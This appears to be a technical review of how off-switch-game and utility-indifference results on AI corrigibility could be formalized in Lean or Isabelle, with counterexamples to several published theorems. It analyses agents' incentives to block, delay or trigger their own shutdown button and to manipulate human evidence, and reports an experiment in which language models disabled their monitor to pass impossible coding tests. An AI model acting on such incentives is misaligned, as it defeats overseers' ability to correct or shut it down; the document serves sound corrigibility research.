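Since max(U, 0) is at least both U and 0, its expectation is at least both E[U] and 0. For the strict version, waiting beats acting by E[max(−U, 0)] and beats switching off by E[max(U, 0)]. Both differences are positive because each is the expectation of a quantity that is never negative and is positive with positive probability.

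In slightly simplified Lean, the statement and proof of the weak inequality are:

```
theorem wait_best (μ : Measure ℝ) [IsProbabilityMeasure μ]
    (h : Integrable (fun u => u) μ) :
    max (∫ u, u ∂μ) 0 ≤ ∫ u, max u 0 ∂μ :=
  max_le (integral_mono h h.pos_part (fun u => le_max_left u 0))
         (integral_nonneg (fun u => le_max_right u 0))
```

The theorem needs no MDP because it involves no states, transitions or policies over time. Isabelle has the same facts about integrals, and either library could include the theorem today. The statement omits only the human, so to make it recognizable as a result about the off-switch game, a formalizer should define π and Δ as above and prove that π(u)·u = max(u, 0) for the rational policy.

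Lean would also accept the theorem without the hypothesis h, which requires that E[U] exists. If E[U] does not exist, Lean sets the integral of U to its placeholder value, 0. The left side is then max(0, 0) = 0, and the right side is never negative. For example, suppose U is 2ⁿ or −2ⁿ, each with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, for n = 1, 2, 3, and so on. The expectation of max(U, 0) is ½ + ½ + ½ + …, which is infinite, so Lean sets the right side to 0 as well. The theorem then becomes 0 ≤ 0, which gives no information about the robot. The strict version would become 0 < 0, which is false, so anyone who tried to prove it without h would notice the problem.

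The theorem doesn't need the hypothesis if it is stated in terms of the two advantages of waiting, E[max(−U, 0)] and E[max(U, 0)]. Mathlib has a second integral, for non-negative functions, that takes values from 0 to ∞, so it needs no placeholder. In this example both advantages are ∞, which correctly makes waiting the best move.

### A human who makes mistakes

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting in the first example is worth 0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e. This is more than 0.2 only if e is below 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let an unaccompanied toddler switch it off on the way to preschool.

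Their model of a fallible human makes mistakes less likely when more is at stake:

π(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u/β))

A larger β means a more random human. In the example, waiting is best while β is below about 2.47. The paper describes β = 0 as the rational human, which is correct as a limit. But Lean evaluates u/0 as 0, so the formula gives π(u) = ½ for every u, which describes a completely random human. A formal definition should treat β = 0 separately or require β > 0.

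A corollary states that, for a robot certain of U, waiting is optimal if and only if the human is rational. This is too strong as a formal statement, because only the human's choice at the value the robot believes in matters. A robot certain that U = 5 loses nothing by waiting for a human who would wrongly approve an action worth −3. If the robot is certain that U = 0, waiting is optimal whatever the human does. The corrected claim is that, for a robot certain that U = u with u ≠ 0, waiting is optimal exactly when the human would make the right choice at u. The formula for Δ in the proof also appears to have its two cases swapped. It should be −u(1 − π(u)) for u ≥ 0 and u·π(u) for u < 0.

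### The human as a second player

In game theory, players maximize their utility, so a human who errs at random is not strictly a player. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) replaces this human with a rational one whose utility function is random. "Nature", a fictitious player that makes the chance moves, draws U and then decides whether the human maximizes U or −U, and the robot sees neither result. A human who maximizes −U always chooses wrongly, so the probability of this type is the error rate. Game theorists call this replacement a Harsanyi transformation.

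The main theorem computes the value of waiting from five numbers. Let p be the probability that U ≥ 0. Let m⁺ and m⁻ be the average of U when U ≥ 0 and when U < 0, and let r⁺ and r⁻ be the probabilities that the human is rational in those two cases. Then

value of waiting = p·r⁺·m⁺ + (1 − p)·(1 − r⁻)·m⁻

In the example, this gives 0.6 − e again. The printed theorem has r⁻ where 1 − r⁻ should be, although its proof uses the correct factor. With a rational human, the printed formula gives waiting a value of 0.2 instead of 0.6. The corollary has a related error. By its test, the robot prefers acting to waiting when −p·r⁺·m⁺ + (1 − p)·r⁻·m⁻ is positive, but neither term can be positive. The first term should be p·(1 − r⁺)·m⁺. In the example, the corrected test is e > 0.4.

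The corrected theorem still needs the hypothesis that, once the sign of U is known, the human's mistakes do not depend on the size of U. Otherwise, multiplying r⁺ by m⁺ is not valid. Let U be 9 or 1 with probability 0.4 each and −4 with probability 0.2, and suppose the human's only mistake is to block the action when U = 1. Waiting is worth 0.4 · 9 = 3.6 and acting is worth 3.2. But p = 0.8, r⁺ = ½ and m⁺ = 5, so the formula gives waiting a value of only 2, and a robot using it would act. An independent check produced this counterexample and those below to later work on the game.

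Wängberg and colleagues present their result as covering any human policy that depends on U, but the noisy human modeled by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues violates this condition. The expression E[π(U)·U] has no such restriction, so a formalization should start from it and derive the five-number formula as a special case.

### When the human does not know everything

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. Chance draws a state s, and each player receives a signal that may depend on it. The robot chooses its move based on its own signal. If it waits, the human uses their own signal to decide whether to approve the action or press the switch. Both players receive ua(s) if the action happens and uo(s) if it does not. The sets of states and signals are finite.

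In slightly simplified Lean, with `signal s h a` for the probability that the human sees h and the robot sees a in state s, the central definitions are:

```
value πA πH    :=  ∑ s, ∑ h, ∑ a, prior s * signal s h a *
                     (if happens (πA a) (πH h) then ua s else uo s)
Optimal πA πH  :=  ∀ σA σH, value σA σH ≤ value πA πH
```

An optimal policy pair is the best joint plan the players could agree on before seeing their signals. Randomizing cannot improve on the best deterministic pair, so the definitions can omit randomized policies. There are finitely many deterministic pairs, so an optimal one exists.

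In their main example, the robot has obtained some code for deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The code is either legacy or modern, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code yields 0, and running it yields:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
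| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the robot always waits. The code is worth −1 on average with version 1.0 and 2 on average with version 2.0, so the human approves it only with version 2.0. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. Now suppose the robot runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code, while the human still approves only with version 2.0. The expected payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which is higher than for any other pair of strategies. The human is rational and both players have the same goal, but the robot still bypasses the human half the time. If it always waited, the human would have to refuse the legacy code that works on version 1.0 to avoid the modern code that crashes it.

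There are only 36 strategy pairs. Multiplying the payoffs by 4 makes them whole numbers, and Lean's `decide` tactic, which settles a finite question by computation, could then check every pair.

### When waiting is still optimal

Garber and colleagues also give a condition that restores the original result. The robot's signal is redundant if it carries no further information about the state once the human's signal is known. They state in Proposition 4.3 that some optimal pair then has the robot always wait. If the human's signal is redundant instead, some optimal pair has the robot never wait. The robot's signal is redundant in the original game because the human's signal is U itself and the robot's is constant.

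A direct proof of the first half uses the inequality from the start of this section. Let D(h) be the expected value of ua − uo when the human's signal is h. By redundancy, learning the robot's signal as well would not change this expected value. For any strategy pair, the expected payoff is E[uo] plus the expected value of a term that equals D(h) when the action happens and 0 otherwise, so it is at most E[uo] + E[max(D(h), 0)]. A robot that always waits, with a human who approves exactly when D(h) ≥ 0, attains this bound.

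The published proof relies on a more local statement, Proposition A.10, whose second half is false as printed. That half concerns signals from which the robot can tell that the human knows what the robot has seen. It states that any optimal pair of policies remains optimal if the robot switches to waiting at those signals and the human's policy stays the same. A counterexample needs only one state, in which acting yields 1 and not acting yields 0. Suppose the robot acts and the human's policy is to refuse if asked. This pair is optimal because the robot never asks, but if the robot starts waiting, the payoff falls to 0 unless the human's policy changes too. The counterexample does not affect Proposition 4.3, which claims only that some suitable pair exists.

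### More information, less waiting

It might seem that a better-informed human should make the robot wait more. Garber and colleagues refute this with three versions of the operating system and two types of code, all six combinations being equally likely:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, the best plan is for the robot always to wait, which yields a payoff of 1. If the human sees the full version number, always waiting yields 7/6, but running type A at once and waiting with type B yields 4/3, because the human can then block only the −5 outcome. Giving the human more information can therefore make the robot wait less, and so can giving the robot less information.

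The formal claim is that the set of signals at which the robot waits becomes strictly smaller "in optimal policy pairs". A formalizer must decide whether this means some optimal pair or all of them. Each version of the example has only one optimal pair, so the proof works either way.

Part of the explanation is that waiting conveys information. In the first example, a human who knows the robot's plan can infer from being asked that the code is modern. But a human who ignored this inference would still refuse with version 1.0 and approve with version 2.0, and the robot's best reply would be the same. Garber and colleagues show that the other surprising results also hold for such a human.

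If the robot can report its whole signal to the human, some optimal plan has it always wait. In the file example, reporting the type of code raises the payoff to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. If the robot has only a limited set of messages, adding one more can change it from always waiting to almost never waiting, although more information or more messages never lower the best payoff.

Theorem 4.7 states that one pair of signals is at least as good as another in every game exactly when adding noise to the first pair can reproduce the second. The players may coordinate their noise through a shared random draw, but arbitrary joint noise is not allowed because it could reveal one player's signal to the other. The "if" direction is easy, since players with the better signals can add the noise themselves. For the converse, Garber and colleagues cite a theorem of Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, which a formalizer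 would have to prove first.

### Objections to the original result

Most published objections concern the assumptions of the 2016 theorem rather than its proof. Garber and colleagues list several. Carey relaxed the assumption that the robot's payoff is exactly the human's. Freedman and Gleave showed that the result requires that asking for human feedback not reduce the payoff. In the first example, if asking reduces the payoff by c, waiting is worth 0.6 − c and is best only while c is below 0.4. Freedman and Gleave also discuss new reasons for the robot to avoid shutdown when the game has many rounds, as does an Arbital article about the "problem of fully updated deference".

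Learning can make the robot less willing to wait for the human. Waiting beats acting only while the human's error rate is below the robot's probability that the action is bad. If the robot's probability that U = +1 rises from 0.6 to 0.95, that limit falls from 0.4 to 0.05. A robot that became certain the action was good would bypass a human with any nonzero error rate, even if its certainty came from a mistake in its prior.

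In the slides for *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2026) objects that a robot uncertain about human utility has an incentive to manipulate the evidence, for example by drugging people so they report being satisfied. The one-round game cannot represent this manipulation because U is fixed before the robot moves and the human already knows it.

Garber and colleagues also consider the objection that their result doesn't matter, because a robot that bypasses the human in an optimal pair is by definition maximizing the human's payoff. They reply that bypassing the human can still be a problem, because a payoff function may not capture everything the human wants.

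### Rewarding the robot for waiting

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) approaches the game with hidden information differently, making the robot's utility a weighted sum of five parts, the first of which directly rewards waiting. The robot can also send the human a message. The last column gives one set of weights that meets the theorem's conditions when the task payoff lies between −1 and 1 and the low-impact part is always 0 or −1.

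| Part | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 7 |
| Switch access | minus the change in the predicted chance that the switch works | 5 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Low impact | minus the average change in a list of other quantities | 3 |
| Task | the payoff from acting or not acting | 1 |

Nayebi calls the weighting lexicographic. In a true lexicographic order, as in a dictionary, later parts matter only when the earlier ones are tied. Here the utility is a single number, and gaps between the weights are meant to have the same effect. If α₁, …, α₅ are the weights and B bounds the task payoff, the conditions are:

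- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c|

The weights must also decrease from first to last. Nayebi describes c as the "smallest negative value" of the low-impact part, but the proof needs the negative value closest to 0.

By Theorem 1, an optimal robot always waits, leaves the switch alone, sends only true messages, has no impact penalty and otherwise pursues its task. It waits because, with the weights in the table, waiting scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1 if the robot leaves the switch-access part at 0, while not waiting scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. This result doesn't depend on the human's rationality or the signals, so the paradoxes about information disappear. But the robot now waits because its utility function rewards waiting, rather than because the human might know better.

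The other claims depend on definitions under which the switch always works. In the 2025 paper, the switch works in a state if pressing it leads to the "off" region, and this region includes every state that pressing the switch leads to. The switch therefore counts as working even if pressing it does nothing, and the switch-access part is always 0. Nayebi corrected this in the workshop version of February 2026 by recording in each state whether the robot is on or off.

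With the corrected definition, waiting no longer guarantees a change of 0. Suppose the switch is broken with probability ½, and the human can see whether it is broken and approves only when it is. After an approval, the robot's estimate that the switch works falls from ½ to 0, although the robot has not touched the switch. The claim about impact also needs the hypothesis that some true message leads to no penalty. For example, every message leads to a penalty if the listed quantities include whether the battery is full, the task uses the battery, and the human always approves.

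Nayebi distinguishes corrigibility from benefit. If acting yields −2, not acting yields −1 and the human always approves, a robot that always waits is corrigible but harmful. Suppose instead that the human always presses the switch when acting is expected to be worse than not acting, and that not acting is worth at least 0 on average. Then a robot that always waits has a non-negative expected payoff. The proof again compares a choice with one of its fixed alternatives.

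A second theorem allows for errors in learning and planning. The abstract mentions mean-squared error, but the theorem makes the stronger assumption that the learning error is bounded for every history. Nayebi measures planning error by the true utility, so the planning error alone bounds how often the robot lies, fails to wait or incurs an impact penalty. The assumption about learning error is therefore unnecessary, and Lean would flag it as an unused hypothesis. Measuring planning error by the learned utility would make the assumption necessary.

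### What many rounds add

Nayebi's third theorem repeats the game for up to T rounds. Its statement needs several new notions:

- histories that record every state, signal, message and move;
- the robot's belief about the hidden state after each history;
- a Markov kernel for the next state;
- an action that creates new agents, and a record of all the agents running;
- a "control meter" from 0 to 1 for how far human oversight has eroded;
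- a definition of corrigibility for many rounds.

This last definition refers to itself, because it requires a corrigible agent to create only corrigible agents. Lean would accept it as a recursion on the number of rounds left. Belief updates also need care, because Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the latest signal. Lean defines division by 0 as 0, so an impossible signal would produce a "belief" whose probabilities are all 0.

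Nayebi's theorem has three parts, and each has a problem that formalization would expose. One part, which bounds the probability of a failure, assumes that certain margins between the weights exceed 2γM/(1 − γ), where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The smallest margin is below α₄, while M is more than 4α₄. So 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which means γ must be below 1/9. The next round then counts for less than a ninth as much as the present one. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards when γ is large, but clipping the task reward would not raise the 1/9 limit, which does not depend on B.

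The proof of this part also subtracts the largest possible effect on later rounds, when it should first multiply that effect by the probability that the robot's move changes. This is easy to fix, because later rounds are unaffected when the move stays the same.

The second part bounds the control meter, which starts at 0 and changes by a drift plus random noise. The formula caps the meter at 1 but lets it fall below 0, so its value is not always between 0 and 1. Adding a floor at 0 would break the proof, which requires that the meter's expected value never rise. For example, if the meter is at 0, there is no drift, and the noise is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, the floor would raise the expected value to 0.05.

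The third part guarantees a net benefit to the human if the errors are small enough. The error bound is useful only if the expected task payoff is at least B after every history without a failure. Since B is the largest possible payoff, the expected payoff must then equal B, which makes the permitted error exactly 0.

Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. In a companion result, Nayebi claims that a randomized algorithm can efficiently decide whether the probability of a violation within a limited number of steps is 0. The algorithm estimates this probability from samples and accepts the agent if the estimate is below ¼, so it would usually accept an agent that misbehaves in 10% of runs. A correct statement would require the algorithm only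 to distinguish agents that never misbehave from those that often do.

### Games in Lean and Isabelle

The closest recent work in Lean is *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), which studies game-playing programs that can read each other's source code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, of at most a given length, that its opponent will cooperate. Earlier researchers had shown that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the permitted length is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when DupocBot plays a related program, CupodBot, and checked their framework in Lean.

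Their framework includes finite two-player games, payoffs and Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Nash equilibrium cannot replace the optimal pairs of Garber and colleagues, because an equilibrium can have a lower payoff. In the file example, suppose the human refuses every request, and the robot runs legacy code without asking and switches itself off when the code is modern. The human cannot gain by changing strategy alone because the robot never asks, and the robot cannot gain because the human would refuse. The payoff is ½, compared with 7/4 for the optimal pair.

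Duclaux and colleagues also extend the theory to programs that receive only a belief about their opponent's code. The belief resembles a signal, but it is about the other player's program rather than the state of the world. They present this extension separately from the part they checked in Lean.

*From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (Ramos and Soria, 2026) uses Lean to check an equilibrium for 14 Pokémon card decks, based on win rates from real tournaments. An untrusted Python program proposed a mix of decks, and Lean checked with exact fractions that no single deck does better against it. The same method would suit small off-switch games, with a program searching for an optimal pair and Lean checking it. Ramos and Soria used `native_decide`, which requires trust in Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The file example has only 36 pairs, few enough for `decide`, which the kernel checks. Larger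 games are harder because, as Garber and colleagues prove, finding an optimal pair is NP-hard.

The Isabelle MDP entries do not cover games, but most of the definitions for the off-switch game need only general parts that both libraries have:

| Notion | Parts available in both libraries | Still to write |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about U, incentive to wait | probability measures, integrals | short definitions |
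| Signals and strategy pairs | finite distributions, functions | short definitions |
| Optimal joint policies | finite sums and maxima | short definitions, redundancy result |
| Comparison of signals | finite distributions | coordinated noise, the theorem of Lehrer and colleagues |
| Beliefs over histories | lists, finite sums | Bayes' rule with a case for impossible signals |
| Corrigibility over many rounds | recursion, Markov kernels | created agents, a repaired control meter |

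## Utility indifference and the shutdown button

Utility indifference does not require that a robot share the human's goals. Its compensating term can correct any utility function, even a bad one.

Suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 if nobody presses its shutdown button and 3 if somebody does, and the probability of a press is 0.2. Its overall expected utility is 0.8 · 10 + 0.2 · 3 = 8.6. Blocking the button would raise this to 10, so the agent would give up as much as 1.4 in utility to block it. If its utility function adds 7 after a press, its expected utility is 10 whatever the probability of a press, and it gains nothing by blocking the button.

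### Worlds with the same history

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against humanity. An AI that minded being destroyed would deal with the person or the detonator first. Armstrong proposed having the detonation depend on a chance event X, such as the outcome of a quantum measurement, and making the AI indifferent to X.

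The model has a set of possible worlds, a probability distribution over them and a utility function u. Armstrong groups together the worlds that have the same history up to X. Within a group, let E₁ be the worlds where X = 1 and E₀ those where X = 0, and write U(E) for the average utility in E. The corrected utility v of a world ω is

v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) if X = 1, and v(ω) = u(ω) otherwise.

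The average of v over E₁ is U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) = U(E₀), the same as over E₀. In the example, this is 3 − 3 + 10 = 10. According to Armstrong's Theorem 2.3, the agent's decisions before X do not depend on the probability that X = 1. But the model contains no decisions, so a formalizer would first have to make the distribution over worlds depend on what the agent does.

### The compensating term

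Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, added the decisions, using a variation on the technique of Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. Their agent takes an action a₁, makes an observation o that shows whether the programmers have pressed the button, and takes a second action a₂. The programmers have a normal utility function U_N, which they don't fully trust, and a function U_S that rewards shutting down. The agent maximizes

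U = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) without a press, and U = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) after one, where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The semicolon marks the action a₁, which selects a probability distribution over observations, and the bar then conditions that distribution on the event before the semicolon. A formal version should follow the same order. Conditioning on a₁ would require probabilities for the agent's own choices, and an action the agent is certain not to take would have probability 0.

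Let q be the probability of a press after a₁. Then

E[U; a₁] = (1 − q) · E[U_N | no press; a₁] + q · ( E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁) ) = E[U_N | no press; a₁].

The probability q no longer appears, so by Theorem 4 of Soares and colleagues, the agent prefers whichever first action has the higher value of E[U_N | no press; a₁]. After a press, it chooses the a₂ that maximizes U_S, because f has the same value for every a₂. For the same reason, the definition of f is not circular, even though f depends on the agent's choice of a₂, which maximizes U, which contains f. In Lean, one can define the best second action from U_N or U_S alone and introduce f afterwards.

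A fixed reward for shutting down would not be enough. If it is too low, the agent accepts a loss to prevent a press, and if it is too high, the agent accepts a loss to cause one. Even a reward that starts at exactly the right level becomes wrong if the agent's prospects change, for example because it wins a lottery. Soares and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that there is a number ζ such that, if the reward is below ζ, the agent prefers a given way of making a press less likely, despite the loss involved. The intended claim is that one ζ works for every reward below it. If a formalizer fixed the reward first, the theorem would be trivial, because ζ could equal the reward and the condition that the reward is below ζ would be false.

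### When a press is impossible or certain

Conditional expectations involve division by the probability of the event. If a press is impossible after a₁, then E[U_S | press; a₁] is 0/0, and the compensation is undefined on paper. Armstrong had already warned that this could cause errors in an implementation. In slightly simplified Lean, with `bestN a o` and `bestS a o` for the highest U_N and U_S available after action a and observation o, the definitions are:

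```
vN a  :=  (∑ o ∉ Press, p a o * bestN a o) / (∑ o ∉ Press, p a o)
vS a  :=  (∑ o ∈ Press, p a o * bestS a o) / (∑ o ∈ Press, p a o)
EU a  :=  (∑ o ∉ Press, p a o * bestN a o)
          + ∑ o ∈ Press, p a o * (bestS a o + vN a - vS a)

theorem indifferent : EU a = vN a
```

If a press is impossible, Lean sets vS to 0, and the compensation in the example becomes 10 instead of 7. This is harmless because the expected utility multiplies the compensation by the probability of a press, which is 0. The placeholder is dangerous when an action makes a press certain. Lean then sets vN to 0, so the compensation is 0 − 3 = −3 and the agent's expected utility is 0.

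Lean would still accept `indifferent` for every action, because both sides are 0 in this case. But suppose U_N is −10 whatever the agent does, as it might be for a robot that can only limit the damage from an accident. An action that makes a press certain scores 0, so the agent presses its own button.

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, ran into the same problem in a simulation. The simulated agent could often predict a press with certainty, and the simulator set undefined conditional values to 0. The agent then worked to delay the press, much as it did without any compensation. Holtman notes that no other constant would have helped.

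One remedy is to assume that every first action leaves some chance that the button is not pressed. Mathlib's `PMF.filter`, which conditions a discrete distribution on an event, enforces this by requiring a proof that the event has nonzero probability. However, the resulting theorem does not cover actions that make a press certain, and an agent that can press its own button has such actions.

### Pressing the button after bad news

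Theorem 4 implies that the agent has an unwelcome incentive to arrange for button presses in bad worlds, even when all the probabilities are positive, because it maximizes its utility conditional on no press.

Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if tails. If the agent only watches, its conditional value given no press is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, no press implies heads, so the conditional value is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though this doesn't make heads more likely. An agent that could not reach its button might instead commit to doing damage after bad luck, so that the programmers would press the button.

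Armstrong's original version groups worlds by their history, which here includes the coin toss. If the arm fails 1% of the time, some worlds have tails and no press. These are worth 0, so the agent gets 0 after tails and expects 5 with or without the arm. Armstrong allows several histories to share one correction, but the proof assumes that X is independent of everything before it. Soares and colleagues use one correction for all observations that can follow a₁ without assuming independence, and the arm makes the press depend on the coin. If the arm never fails, Armstrong's version doesn't work either, because no world has both tails and no press.

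Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might help. The question would then be how much utility the agent would have had in this same world if nobody had pressed the button. Answering it requires a causal model, meaning a function that gives the outcome for each world and each status of the button. Let n stand for everything that the agent does not control, including the coin:

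```
press a n    :  Bool    -- is there a press in world n after action a?
uN a n b     :  ℝ       -- normal utility in world n if the button's status is b
noPress a    :=  ∑ n, prior n * uN a n false
```

The formula for `noPress` sets the button's status to "not pressed" and doesn't change the coin. Suppose that in every world where the button is pressed, the agent receives `uN a n false` plus U_S minus the best available U_S. The U_S terms ensure that it still shuts down. Its expected utility is then `noPress a`, which is 5 with or without the arm. The formula doesn't divide by a probability, so it stays defined even when the button is certain to be pressed.

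The compensation must be computed separately for each world, because knowing the average effect of forcing the button isn't enough. If the agent received the average value of 5 after every press, building the arm would give it 10 after heads and 5 after tails, an average of 7.5.

For one button, this causal model is a function with an extra argument, which either library can express today. A general theory of causal models would need variables that depend on one another through equations, an operation that replaces one equation, and a proof that the equations still have a solution after the replacement. Neither Mathlib nor the Isabelle entries on MDPs appear to contain such a theory. Mathlib does have conditional independence and Markov kernels, which a general theory could use.

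### Holtman's factory

Soares and colleagues describe another flaw, which counterfactuals do not remove. Suppose the agent writes software for construction machines and could make them stop after someone presses the shutdown button. By Theorem 4, it will not accept any loss of U_N to do so, however much U_S would penalize machines that keep running, because the compensation rises by exactly as much as U_S falls.

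Holtman addresses this with an MDP in which the state includes the agent's reward function, so that the agent can consider actions that would change it. The example is a factory that makes ten cars per step. Petrol cars earn 2 each before the button is pressed and −2 after it, and electric cars always earn 1. The agent can also make one fewer car to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a correction, it lobbies for a later press.

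The corrected reward function R equals R_N before the button is pressed, R_S + f in the step just after the press, and R_S in every later step. The correction f is the value an agent with reward function R_N would get from the present state, minus the value an agent with R_S would get from it. If the factory ran forever with γ = 0.9, these values would be 200 and 100, so f would be 100. After a press the agent would then get 100 + 100 = 200, the same as if it could have gone on making petrol cars. In the simulation, the agent with this correction stops lobbying.

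This calculation starts after the coin has landed and does not condition on the button staying unpressed. In a simulation of the coin and the arm, the agent with Soares and colleagues' correction gambled at every probability of winning that Holtman tried, from 0.3 to 0.7. The agent with the new correction gambled only when that probability was at least 0.5, which made the gamble fair or better.

Holtman's main result compares the choices of three agents. For every state x of the world apart from the stored reward function:

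- if the press has just happened or happened earlier, the R-agent takes the same action as the R_S-agent;
- if there has been no press, the R-agent takes the same action as the R_N-agent, where R_N may include an extra penalty described below.

There are three hypotheses. Under C1, the action each of these agents chooses is certain to leave its reward function unchanged. Under C2, the rewards do not depend on which of the three reward functions the agent has, and under C3, neither do the transition probabilities. An appendix gives a modified correction that requires only a version of C1.

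The proof has a gap where Holtman infers from C1 that one can ignore every outcome in which the reward function changes. Suppose that keeping the reward function is worth −1 and rewriting it is worth −2. The agent keeps it, as C1 requires. But if we ignore the outcomes with a changed reward function, the rewriting action has no outcomes left and is worth 0, which makes it the best choice. Taking the maximum only over actions that are certain to preserve the reward function closes the gap. By C1, the agent's choice is among these actions, so the restriction does not change that choice.

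Holtman also substitutes terms inside an infinitely long formula. A proof assistant would need a different argument, which can rest on the uniqueness of the Bellman equation's solution if γ < 1 and rewards are bounded. A formalizer must also assume that the button's phases come in order, so that "just pressed" always leads to "pressed earlier".

The definition of the state also needs care, because Holtman lets the state contain any possible reward function, and a reward function is a function of states. By Cantor's theorem, there are always more real-valued functions on a set than members of the set, so no set of states can have a different state for each reward function. Lean would reject the definition. The usual solution is to store a name for each reward function and define separately which function each name refers to.

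The theorem does not establish whether the R_N-agent would leave the button alone. If people would halve the factory's output after a press, an agent with R_N would lobby to delay the press, and by the theorem so would the corrected agent. Holtman acknowledges that the correction does not cancel incentives that R_N itself creates, and relies on physical measures that make the button hard to tamper with.

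The second flaw is only partly fixed. Suppose the agent rewrote R_S so that it would earn only 60 as measured by the original R_S. After a press it would get 60 + 200 − 100 = 160 instead of 200, so it has a reason to preserve R_S. But if a machine needed after the press breaks down, both terms that involve R_S fall to 60, and the agent still gets 60 + 200 − 60 = 200. Holtman therefore adds a large penalty that applies before the press whenever an R_S-agent could no longer achieve a minimum value.

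### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, replaces the question of what would happen without a press with a question about an available action. The agent gets the ability to reject any update to its goal, including shutdown, at no cost. Every action then has a base part and a choice to accept or reject. A goal G consists of a reward function and a discount rate. The transformed goal has discount rate 0 and the reward

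R_C(s, action) = (value under G of the same base action with rejection) + δ if the agent accepts,

where δ is a small positive bonus. In the example from the start of this section, suppose the agent can also disable the button at a cost of 0.5, and let δ = 1:

| Action | Value under G | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| carry on, reject | 10 | 10 |
| carry on, accept | 8.6 | 11 |
| disable the button, reject | 9.5 | 9.5 |
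| disable the button, accept | 9.5 | 10.5 |

The agent's best action is now to carry on and accept the update. Disabling the button has a drawback and no benefit, because the calculation already includes the assumption that the agent can reject the update.

Theorem 3.1 states that the transformed goal is corrigible for every basic goal G, meaning one whose rewards do not depend on which goals the agent has. It also states that there is no loss of performance under a further condition, roughly that the environment does not react to the agent's goal. In that case, a policy that keeps the base-action probabilities of any optimal policy for G and always accepts is optimal for the transformed goal. It also earns the same expected reward under G as the original policy up to the first update signal.

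The definition of "corrigible" is too weak to support the first claim. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the set of optimal actions would stay the same if the agent were guaranteed to keep its goal through updates sent via designated channels. This guarantee changes only the transition probabilities. If the discount rate is 0 and the reward depends only on the present state and action, those probabilities don't affect which action is best, so every such goal is corrigible. One such goal gives a reward of 1 for disabling the shutdown button and 0 for everything else. Lean would accept a very short proof that the transformed goal is corrigible, but the same proof would work for the button-disabling goal.

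Hudson's proof seems to assume that the reward is recomputed for the new transition probabilities. That reading would exclude the intermediate version of the transformation that Hudson rejects because it still rewards blocking updates, but not the goal that rewards disabling the button. It would also require explicit hypotheses that rejection blocks every update through a designated channel and that rejecting is always optimal under G. Hudson adopts the second in the text "for simplicity".

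The second claim uses the time of the first signal, which Hudson defines as the minimum of a set of natural numbers. If no signal ever comes, the set is empty, and Lean gives its infimum the placeholder value 0. The comparison would then cover only the first step of a run that never ends. Letting the time be ∞ avoids this.

Hudson's "optimal policy" is also a new notion. An agent whose goal may change has to predict what it will do under its next goal, so the policies for all goals must be best responses to one another. Such policies need not exist if the agent must always take the same action under a given goal. Suppose an agent has goal 1, 2 or 3, and at each step it either stops or moves on to the next goal, with goal 1 following goal 3. Stopping is worth 1 under the current goal, 2 under the previous one and 0 under the next one, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent should move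 on if it would stop under the next goal, since stopping one step later is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 under the current goal, and should stop otherwise. Stopping and moving on would therefore have to alternate around a cycle of three goals, which is impossible because three is odd.

Randomized policies, which Hudson allows, solve this example and every other one with finitely many states and actions. But Hudson's states include every possible goal, so there are infinitely many states, and the existence of a solution needs a separate proof. Hudson does address the problem that states contain functions of states, and suggests in an appendix either representing each reward function physically or building reward functions in layers.

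In Hudson's experiments, the transformation changed behaviour. When the shutdown signal came 90% of the time, a small neural network trained with the transformation in a grid world accepted shutdown in 89% of test runs, compared with 6% under standard training. Language models told to pass impossible coding tests disabled their monitor in 73% of cases, but in 1% when the prompt described the transformed goal. The language-model result is weaker evidence, because that prompt also told the models not to disable the monitor.

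The versions differ most in how they define the case without a press:

| Version | The case without a press | Definitions still to write |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong (2010) | worlds with the same history and X = 0 | grouping by history, the agent's decisions |
| Soares and colleagues | average, given no press | short definitions |
| Counterfactual repair | same world, button forced to "not pressed" | a causal model |
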